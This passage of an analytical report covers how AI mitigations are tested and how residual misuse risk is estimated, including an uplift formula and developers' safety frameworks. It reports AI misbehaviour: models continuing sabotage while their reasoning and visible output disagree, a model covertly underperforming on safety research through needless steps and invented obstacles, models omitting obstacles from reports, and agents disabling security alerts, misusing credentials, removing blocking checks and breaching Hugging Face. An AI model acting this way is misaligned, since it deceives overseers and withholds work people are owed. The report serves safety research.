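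That seems right, because a belief that nobody real will get hurt excuses the model only if the belief is reliable, and here it wasn't. Evaluation awareness is therefore a possible cause of harm as well as a problem for measurement. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested.

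Bad test results can also change what a company does. Mint reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model sometimes carried on without permission and misreported its actions in internal tests. Those results could justify the decision without accurately measuring how often the model would do this in real use.

Evaluators can look for bad results more actively by changing where a test starts. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the AI Security Institute describes 297 scenarios in which a model acts as a research agent inside an AI company. None of the four Claude models it tested sabotaged the research unprompted. The institute then started the models partway through a task that another model had already begun to sabotage, with that model's reasoning included.

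| Model | How often it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model in real use may seldom take over a task that another model has begun to sabotage, so these percentages don't estimate everyday risk. But they show a difference between models that all scored zero on the ordinary version of the test. The institute also found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, which weakens the zero scores as evidence more than it weakens the positive results.

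A model can also show no sabotage because it refuses the task and so never has the chance. In an earlier round of testing, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four models (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so their clean results on the ordinary test are more informative.

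### Covert underperformance

When a model refuses openly, the researcher at least knows that the work hasn't been done. But OpenAI's staff found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do the work badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. thezvi quotes OpenAI's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

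OpenAI measured the problem with pairs of coding tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but their names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety version and about 16% for the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Because only the presentation changed, the gap is much better evidence about the cause than a comparison of ordinary safety and capabilities work would be.

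OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what caused the gap. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from IT之家, gives the results.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts are connected with the drop, but doesn't prove that they caused it, because the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways too. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is overcautious about work that looks dangerous, such as training another model to evade monitoring. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits this explanation. OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning that it was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule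 out motives that Astra hadn't written down.

Researchers disagreed about how reassuring this is. In the discussion that thezvi collected, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thought safety research resembles what models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an open refusal. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied to a similar explanation that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Both can be right, because the motive may be harmless, but a researcher who doesn't know the model is holding back will still draw wrong conclusions from its work.

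If overcaution is the cause, a mitigation for one harm may have contributed to another. The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training continued. OpenAI also found that a grader used in this training scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full effort in certain tests. These findings don't establish the cause, but they suggest that developers should check a mitigation for new kinds of misbehaviour as well as the kind it was meant to reduce.

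Covert underperformance could also make other mitigations look better than they are. Suppose a company asks Astra to build attacks on a new monitoring system, and Astra secretly builds weak ones. The monitor will catch them, and the company will overestimate how well it works. IT之家 describes a case in which Astra left some code broken because fixing it might have helped an experiment on evading monitors, and didn't tell the researchers. thezvi notes that the AI Security Institute and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had been looking for sabotage of safety research for some time, and that many people had thought the worry far-fetched.

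### Getting better evidence

The most direct remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. According to its Alignment Science Blog, it has also developed a measure of how easily a judge can distinguish transcripts of its coding audits from those of real use. But a model may still recognize a test that the judge can't, particularly if the model is more capable than the judge.

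OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For coding tasks, another model simulates the software tools. The comparison is fair because all the models face the same realistic situation. The simulated tools are the weak point, because an inconsistent response can reveal that the situation is artificial.

Held-out scenarios, which the developer keeps out of training, show whether an improvement extends beyond the situations the model trained on, as Anthropic's wider assessment did for the blackmail work. They need to be quite unlike the training scenarios, since a new blackmail story with different names would be weak evidence that the improvement extends further. They also become less informative once a developer has used them to choose between training methods, because a good score is then partly a result of that choice.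 A model can still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test, so held-out scenarios don't help much against evaluation awareness.

Evidence from real use largely avoids both problems, because the work is real and nobody designed it to resemble the training. It also reveals failures that testers didn't think of. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled them.

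Evidence from real use is a poor basis for comparing a model's behaviour before and after a mitigation. Users and tasks change between versions, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Rare failures take a long time to appear. By the rule of three, observing no failures in n independent tasks shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A company could make the comparison fairer by randomly assigning similar internal tasks to versions with and without the mitigation, though only for failures that are safe to risk.

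OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to look for failures that are too dangerous to wait for. The agents have a lot of computing power and repeatedly change a task in response to what the model does. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data. Such audits are good for showing that a failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen, because the auditor is looking for the conditions that produce it.

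Interpretability tools could in principle detect that a model recognises a test even when it never writes this down. To trust the tools, researchers need to try them on cases where the answer is already known. *AuditBench*, described on Anthropic's blog, provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Success on these models is encouraging, but an implanted behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

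Researchers can also change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* with models that may behave well only because they expect a reward. They cite an earlier program that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but the two behaviours looked identical until the coin was moved.

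A developer could study a mitigation in much the same way, by comparing copies of a model with and without it and varying how inclined each copy is to think it is being tested. If the copy with the mitigation behaves better even when it thinks the situation is real, recognising the test can't fully explain the improvement. That conclusion would still depend on whether the researchers had changed what the model believes or only what it writes about its beliefs.

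## What residual risk is and how it is estimated

A developer may know how often its safeguards fail in tests and still not know how much harm the failures would cause. To estimate that harm, the developer also needs information such as how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist, and what they could do without it.

### Residual, inherent and marginal risk

ISO defines residual risk as the risk remaining after risk treatment, a definition reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). Since knowingly keeping a risk counts as treatment, the residual risk can be as large as the original one. ISO also notes that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. An estimate leaves these out, so the actual residual risk may be higher.

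NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) uses the same definition and adds that residual risk directly affects users and communities. NIST wants providers to document it so that they think through the risks of a release and so that users know what they may face. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) separates actual residual risk from target residual risk, the amount an organisation would prefer to carry. A developer that calls its residual risk acceptable is comparing the two, so readers need to know both.

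Inherent risk is the starting point. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* defines it as the risk to an organisation before its managers act specifically to change the risk's severity. For an AI model, this is roughly the risk of releasing it with no mitigations. The definition comes from corporate risk management, which deals mainly with risks to the organisation itself. A well-insured company could have little residual risk in that sense even if the risk to the public remained high.

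Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what exists anyway, so estimating it requires a baseline as well as an estimate for the release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for dangers that AI creates, such as a rogue AI system. It also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

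*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline for marginal risk is a world without modern AI or one that already contains the most dangerous available models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but reports that some companies now measure it against their rivals' models. If companies also included models they expect rivals to release in the baseline, each could justify behaving recklessly on the grounds that the others will. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that, for a model with published weights, a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm could follow.

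### A 1% attack success rate can mean almost any risk

Suppose two chatbots each produce a scam message in 1% of attempts to get one. People make a million attempts a year on the first, and one in ten of the resulting 10,000 messages costs a victim $1,000, so losses total $1 million a year. People make only 1,000 attempts a year on the second, and one in 100 of the resulting messages costs a victim $1,000, so the expected loss is $100 a year.

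Those figures are residual risks, but the marginal risks may be much smaller. If 90% of the first chatbot's victims would have lost the same money to a message the scammer wrote without help, the chatbot adds $100,000 of losses.

For weapons, an attack success rate is an even weaker measure of risk, because an attacker needs many answers, has to act on them correctly, and may give up at any point.

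### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could use tests of its safeguards to estimate yearly harm. The estimate covers attempts by novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. An attempt counts if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

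The developer first hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, and gives them harmful requests that represent one route to the harm. Evaluators record how many requests each person fulfils over time and score each answer against what the unprotected model would give. Because account bans would interrupt the test, evaluators only tell red-teamers when they would have been banned, then add to their totals the time it takes to get around a ban, which a second team measures.

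The time spent evading safeguards then goes into a formula for yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral runs over every length of time from zero upwards. It gives the chance of success averaged over how long people persist.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Expected harm per year |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected harm from each successful attempt |
| t | Time a person spends on an attempt |
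| T, f_T(t) | T is the time a randomly chosen person is willing to spend, and f_T(t) is its probability density, which describes how common each length of time is |
| p(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds |

The chance of success depends on what help is available, so there are three versions of p(t): p_none with no AI assistant, p_pre with the unprotected assistant and p_post with the protected one. Each gives its own yearly risk. The uplift, U, is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with none:

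U = R_post − R_none

The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, but by the paper's own definitions this should be p_none. "Uplift" usually means the increase in one person's chance of causing harm. Here it means the marginal risk, which is the extra harm per year from everyone who tries to cause harm, compared with a world without the assistant.

Safeguards enter the calculation as added time:

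p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests the assistant has fulfilled for a person, and Q is the number the person would make per week with the unprotected assistant. So r/Q is how many weeks r requests would take without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. For example, someone who makes five requests a week would make 20 in four weeks. If evading the safeguards for those 20 takes eight more weeks, the person's chance of success after 12 weeks with the protected assistant equals their chance after four weeks with the unprotected one. E(r) varies from person to person, so the full calculation uses a range of values.

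### A worked example

Suppose people make 10 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Half of the attempts stop after four weeks and the other half after 12 weeks. All the numbers are invented.

| Help available | Chance of success after 4 weeks | Chance of success after 12 weeks | Average chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 55 |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 5% | 3% | 300 |
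| Model with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% | 60 |

The yearly risk with safeguards, or residual risk, is 10 × 1,000 × 0.6%, or 60 units, compared with an inherent risk of 300 in this example. The safeguards reduce the marginal risk, which is the risk added by the model, from 245 units to 5. A company could truthfully say that its safeguards cut total risk by 80% or that they cut marginal risk by 98%.

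Now suppose that persistent attackers tend to find a reusable jailbreak after a couple of months. People who stop after four weeks do no better than before, but the 12-week chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. Residual risk nearly doubles, from 60 to 110, while uplift rises elevenfold, from 5 to 55. Uplift here started as a small difference between two similar numbers, so a modest error in either can change it by a large factor.

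Defences outside the company can also lower terms in the formula. Better hospitals or vaccines could reduce D, and better screening of DNA orders could reduce every version of p(t). Halving D would halve uplift and also the 55 units of risk that exist without any AI, which safeguards on the model cannot reduce.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formula. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that the result overstates the risk.

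One assumption is that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, because people share jailbreaks. This doesn't bias the expected harm if the average chance of success is right, but it makes several successes in the same year more likely. With independent attempts, the safeguarded model in the example has about a 6% chance per year of leading to at least one successful attack. If all ten attempts succeeded or failed together, there would be a 0.6% chance of ten attacks in the same year. The expected harm is 60 units in both cases, but ten simultaneous attacks could overwhelm emergency services that could cope with one, and the figure of 1,000 units per success would then be too low.

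The calculation also assumes that the AI assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. But the assistant might also persuade more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts to 20 a year, the risk with safeguards would be 120 and the uplift 65, even though the safeguards worked as well as before. Early progress could also encourage people to keep going. But some people would give up as soon as the company banned them or they feared a report to the police, and a calculation in hours would leave that out.

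The formula also assumes that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, at a steady daily rate, and gain nothing from asking for more. In practice, attackers could skip the best-protected questions and look for those answers elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the red team start with the easiest requests.

The assumption of a steady daily rate is harder to defend. In the paper's example, the company patches its safeguards every day, and experts judge that a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day. A new jailbreak would therefore yield only about three useful answers before the company fixed it. That estimate seems doubtful if the attacker can ask 100 questions on the first day and save the answers for later. Some questions only come up once the work is under way, but many can be asked at the start.

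### When safeguards suddenly fail

An estimate made before release can quickly become out of date, because far more people attack a public product than a red team can include. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing and updating the estimate after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this deadline arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it would be short enough.

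In the simulation, people begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant starts to behave like the unprotected version. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. In the worked example, someone who has spent 12 weeks working against the safeguards has made as much progress as they would have in four weeks with the unprotected version. If the safeguards then failed, eight more weeks would raise that person's chance of success from 1% to 5%.

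Clymer and colleagues ran this simulation many times and combined the results. With their example settings, yearly risk took three months to cross the limit, because attempts are slow and most people had only just started to benefit from the jailbreak. A company that responded within a month would therefore stay below the limit.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, not when the company notices it, so if repairs take a month, the company has two months to discover a method that its users may be keeping secret. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts. People still have the answers they already received after their access is cut off.

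The argument is weakest for fast attacks. If a few answers let someone do serious damage within days, as may be true of some cyberattacks, a month is far too long. Clymer and colleagues say their approach probably wouldn't work for such threats and leave the problem unsolved. The approach also can't help once a company has published a model's weights.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

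The formula has seven inputs, and a test of the safeguards supplies only one of them, E(r). Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm per success, how long people persist and how likely they are to succeed without AI. They also use capability tests to help estimate Q and the chance of success with the unprotected assistant. There is little data on how many novices try to build a biological weapon each year, so critics can reasonably object that the numerical result is a guess.

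Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the formula as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and advise caution wherever a conclusion depends heavily on its details. But they argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer can use pessimistic inputs, but using them everywhere may cause false alarms and burden the developer unnecessarily.

The reply is right within limits, because a company that releases a model without a calculation is still guessing at all these quantities, and others can't inspect its guesses. The uncertainty also affects some conclusions less than others. The number of attempts and the harm per success multiply every risk in the worked example equally, so they cancel out of any percentage. The safeguards remove 98% of the uplift whether people make 10 attempts a year or 10,000. A claim that safeguards remove most of the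 added risk can therefore be supported even when these two quantities are very uncertain, but a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable can't, because 2% of an unknown quantity is also unknown.

Even the percentage depends on the chances of success. It falls to 78% if the 12-week chance with safeguards is 2%. A developer that uses the formula should therefore report which input, if wrong, would change its decision, and how large the error would have to be.

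The calculation is part of a safety case. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise a class of risk above a stated limit. Three claims support it: no other route to the harm adds enough risk to breach the limit, the safeguards and procedures keep risk from the main route below it, and the safeguards stay in place. Much of the evidence for these claims is expert assessment, including the evidence that the inputs are cautious, but critics can at least see from the structure which judgements to challenge. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the case as one possible path and says developers may have to keep revising its assumptions.

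### Words, numbers and safety margins

Most published estimates of residual risk use words such as "low", which is a legitimate form of risk analysis. Organisations often rate likelihood and impact separately as low, medium or high, for example, then combine the ratings in a grid. A numerical estimate can be more informative. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a curve showing the chance that an imaginary organisation will lose more than a given amount in a year. Its chance of losing $5 million or more is about 38%.

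Numbers make risks easier to compare and add up, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that they can also hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports. For the worked example, "between 5 and 55 units a year, depending mainly on how well persistent attackers do" is a better summary than "5 units". A developer that prefers words can set numerical ranges for them before it sees the results, as Clymer and colleagues propose. Otherwise, the results may influence what it counts as "low".

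Misaligned behaviour is even harder to quantify. *Open Problems* notes that there are no relevant historical data on humans losing control of an AI system, and ordinary monitoring can't make up for that. If a company sees no serious failures in 100,000 independent tasks, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to about 3 in 100,000, or about 30 failures a year if the system performs a million tasks a year. The harm from each failure could range from a deleted file to a catastrophe. NIST says that a lack of good measurements implies neither a high risk nor a low one.

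A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between its risk estimate and its risk limit in case the estimate is wrong. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as described in *Open Problems*, requires a margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests missing some of its abilities, and people getting around the mitigations. *Open Problems* finds that companies often leave such margins out.

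The size of a margin is hard to choose. Suppose a company sets a limit of 50 units of uplift a year and requires its estimate to be at least ten times lower. An estimate of 5 units just passes. But if the 12-week chance of success is really 2%, the true uplift is 55 units and the company has breached its limit despite the margin. It would do better to apply the margin to the doubtful input, by calculating the uplift with a 2% chance from the start, so that it sees the problem before release.

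### Who may accept a risk

ISO defines risk acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk, and says that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. The decision belongs to a risk owner, a person or body with the authority to manage the risk and accountability for it. According to Quinn and colleagues, when residual risk is too high, the owner first looks for further controls to reduce it. If these would cost more than the activity is worth, the owner may avoid the risk, for example by cancelling the activity. Senior management makes the final decision on any further action against risks to the whole organisation.

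Letting an organisation's leaders decide how much risk to accept works well when the organisation bears most of the loss. But when a company releases an AI model, most of the potential victims have no say in that decision. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It defers to laws and existing guidelines and, where there are none, leaves the decision to the organisation.

Older industries have stricter rules about acceptable risk. *Open Problems* gives the example of American aviation, where the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic failures may occur. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For nuclear plants in Britain, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

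For risks that are neither intolerable nor clearly negligible, British safety law applies the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The risk owner has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is more demanding than meeting a limit. Suppose a new filter would lower the yearly risk in the worked example from 60 units to 58. A company with a limit of 50 units of uplift already meets it and could skip the filter. Under ALARP, it would have to add the filter unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the two units of harm prevented each year.

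ALARP may also help in assessing the risk of human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that if the severity of extinction is effectively infinite, even a negligible chance of it makes the total risk infinite, so every possible release looks equally unacceptable. The paper argues that ALARP eases this problem because the owner can ask what else would reduce the risk and at what cost. Somebody still has to judge what cost would be disproportionate to a small reduction in the chance of extinction.

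A company also has to decide whether a model's combined risks are acceptable. Some industries allow one risk to increase if another falls by at least as much. *Open Problems* doubts that this transfers easily to AI, where the risks include deaths, financial losses and violations of privacy. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a release.

### Proposals from safety engineering

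Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of what makes it useful. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and rely on tests finding nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because planes didn't crash in tests.

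One proposal is for developers to identify hazards at the start, eliminate those they can, reduce the others, and record what remains. A hazard log would track each hazard and the actions taken against it, and a named risk owner would either accept the remaining risk or pay for further work. The proposal also includes suggested industry standards for how reliable particular protections have to be, similar to the safety integrity levels used for cars, though engineers have long had reservations about those levels.

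They also dispute the view of Bowen and colleagues that, under British military standards, developers need only one convincing safety case, after which testing can stop. Military safety assessment continues until the equipment is retired. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues meets this part of the criticism, because testing continues after release and can lead the company to withdraw access. But it doesn't consider whether the company could have removed the dangerous capability before finishing the model. Safety engineers generally prefer such design changes to guards added later, because guards can fail, and prefer guards to warnings, because users can ignore warnings.

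The proposals are stronger on process than on measurement. Feakins and colleagues illustrate residual risk with OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training, and suggest that the developer could accept the scheming that remained. But OpenAI and Apollo Research measured only how often the model misbehaved in tests. To estimate residual risk, the developer would need to know how often the model misbehaves in real use and how much harm results, and a hazard log can't provide either figure.

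*Open Problems* raises a more basic doubt about whether safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and the method is less useful when the dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. It can't rule out unknown risks, so a well-organised argument could create a false sense of safety. That is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but no other method of estimating residual risk can rule out unknown risks either.

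## How companies report mitigations, and what reviewers found

AI developers mostly set their own standards for residual risk. OpenAI does this in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains OpenAI's own rules, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which the table describes as of September 2025.

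| Framework | What the company has to show | Standard for the remaining risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Which safeguards cover each route to severe harm, and how well they work | "Sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A written justification for accepting the risk | "Acceptable", with a safety margin | OpenAI, with advice from the same group and sometimes outside experts |
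| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A regular report on abilities, mitigations and overall risk | The benefits to society outweigh the risks | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A safety case for each dangerous level of capability that a model reaches | An "acceptable" increase in the likelihood of severe harm | An internal governance body |

None of these standards includes a number, so each depends on the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

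### OpenAI's Safeguards Reports

Before OpenAI releases a model with a dangerous capability, its staff list the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and the result that would be good enough. OpenAI then records the evidence, its assessment of the residual risk and any important limitations in a Safeguards Report. It uses "safeguards" for measures against misaligned behaviour as well as misuse.

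The evidence OpenAI needs depends on its argument. It can argue that malicious users won't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. A jailbreak test supports only the argument about refusals. For misaligned behaviour, OpenAI can argue, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions or that it has no way to carry out a harmful plan.

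Choosing a passing result in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad one. But the framework doesn't specify how low the residual risk has to be. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already create. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

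OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability results and its reasons for releasing a model. For the most capable models, it also promises information about the safeguards, but not the Safeguards Report itself. It may summarise or redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

These disclosures can include bad news. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI had also found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it changed what they refuse. Readers can learn more from an admission like this than from another claim that safeguards are robust, because it shows that the tests can produce a result the company doesn't want.

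In April 2025, OpenAI's framework didn't yet specify what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. OpenAI said that if a model reached that level first, it would halt further development until it had specified them, but that it expected to update the framework before then. In August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and began rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, apparently before it had finished the new rules.

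During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under any framework that adds safeguards as models become more capable, underestimating a model's capabilities can leave it without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing required.

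OpenAI has since begun to apply its safety arguments to training as well as release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still writing a framework for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes closed computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

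The Frontier Governance Framework uses the word "acceptable" for the remaining risk, but this is hardly more precise. The framework sorts models into three tiers for several kinds of danger. In the middle tier for biology, for example, a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The tiers describe what models can do, not how much risk may remain after OpenAI adds safeguards. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. But safeguards are presumably sufficient when the remaining risk is acceptable, so the definition is close to circular.

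### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the whole company, including models that only its staff can use. The company expects to publish one every three to six months. For each threat, it assesses how much its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment is a useful check on the first, since a company can add little risk to an industry that is already very dangerous.

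In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave the following ratings for Claude Opus 4.6 and its other models.

| Threat | Mitigations listed in the summary | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that uses it | Internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development | Monitoring of research abilities and checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
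| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, jailbreak repairs, vetting of exempt users and security against theft | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The measures listed for automated research and for new weapons only assess danger, so those two ratings depend mainly on Anthropic's judgement that its models weren't capable enough to be dangerous in these areas. For example, it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research.

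Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and staying in business would let it do beneficial things, such as showing other developers that safer practices are practical and informing the world about AI. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since withholding a model that would have helped doctors can also lead to deaths. But the test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a company that thinks its influence is very valuable could justify a great deal of it. Anthropic is also a poor judge of its own value to the world.

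Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It hadn't requested one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, and for having no binding rules for models used inside the company in a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also pointed to precautions that required sacrifices, such as keeping the first Mythos-class models from general release for about four months and accepting biology filters that block legitimate work. Those sacrifices are good evidence that the company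 takes the risks seriously, but weak evidence that the safeguards work.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds and eleven whose policies cover model weight security. Google DeepMind is in both groups. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case that considers how likely and how harmful misuse would be. It makes the model generally available only after an internal body approves the safety case.

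The framework's standard is closer to marginal risk than OpenAI's is, because it concerns the increase in the likelihood of severe harm. To apply it, Google DeepMind needs an estimate of how likely severe harm would be without the model. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind decides for itself what "acceptable" means.

### The EU code and California's law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. Given how the company releases the model, its mitigations must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a model report that justifies its decision and describes foreseeable conditions in which the justification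 would no longer hold.

The final code kept a version of the comparison that Bowen and colleagues had welcomed in the second draft. In the model report, companies have to compare the risks with mitigations in place to the risks when evaluators have fully elicited the model's abilities. This is useful, but it misses the effect of any filtering of the training data. The public may also see much less than the AI Office does, because companies only have to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

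California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover how they review whether their mitigations are adequate. When they release a new leading model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It sets no limit on the risk that remains after mitigation, and it doesn't require developers to compare models with and without mitigations.

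Two companies that both call catastrophic risk "low" may not be talking about the same events, because definitions of the term differ. OpenAI's legal framework follows SB 53 in covering incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its Preparedness Framework covers only harms that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people would count under OpenAI's legal framework but might not under the other two definitions.

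### Following a claim to its conclusion

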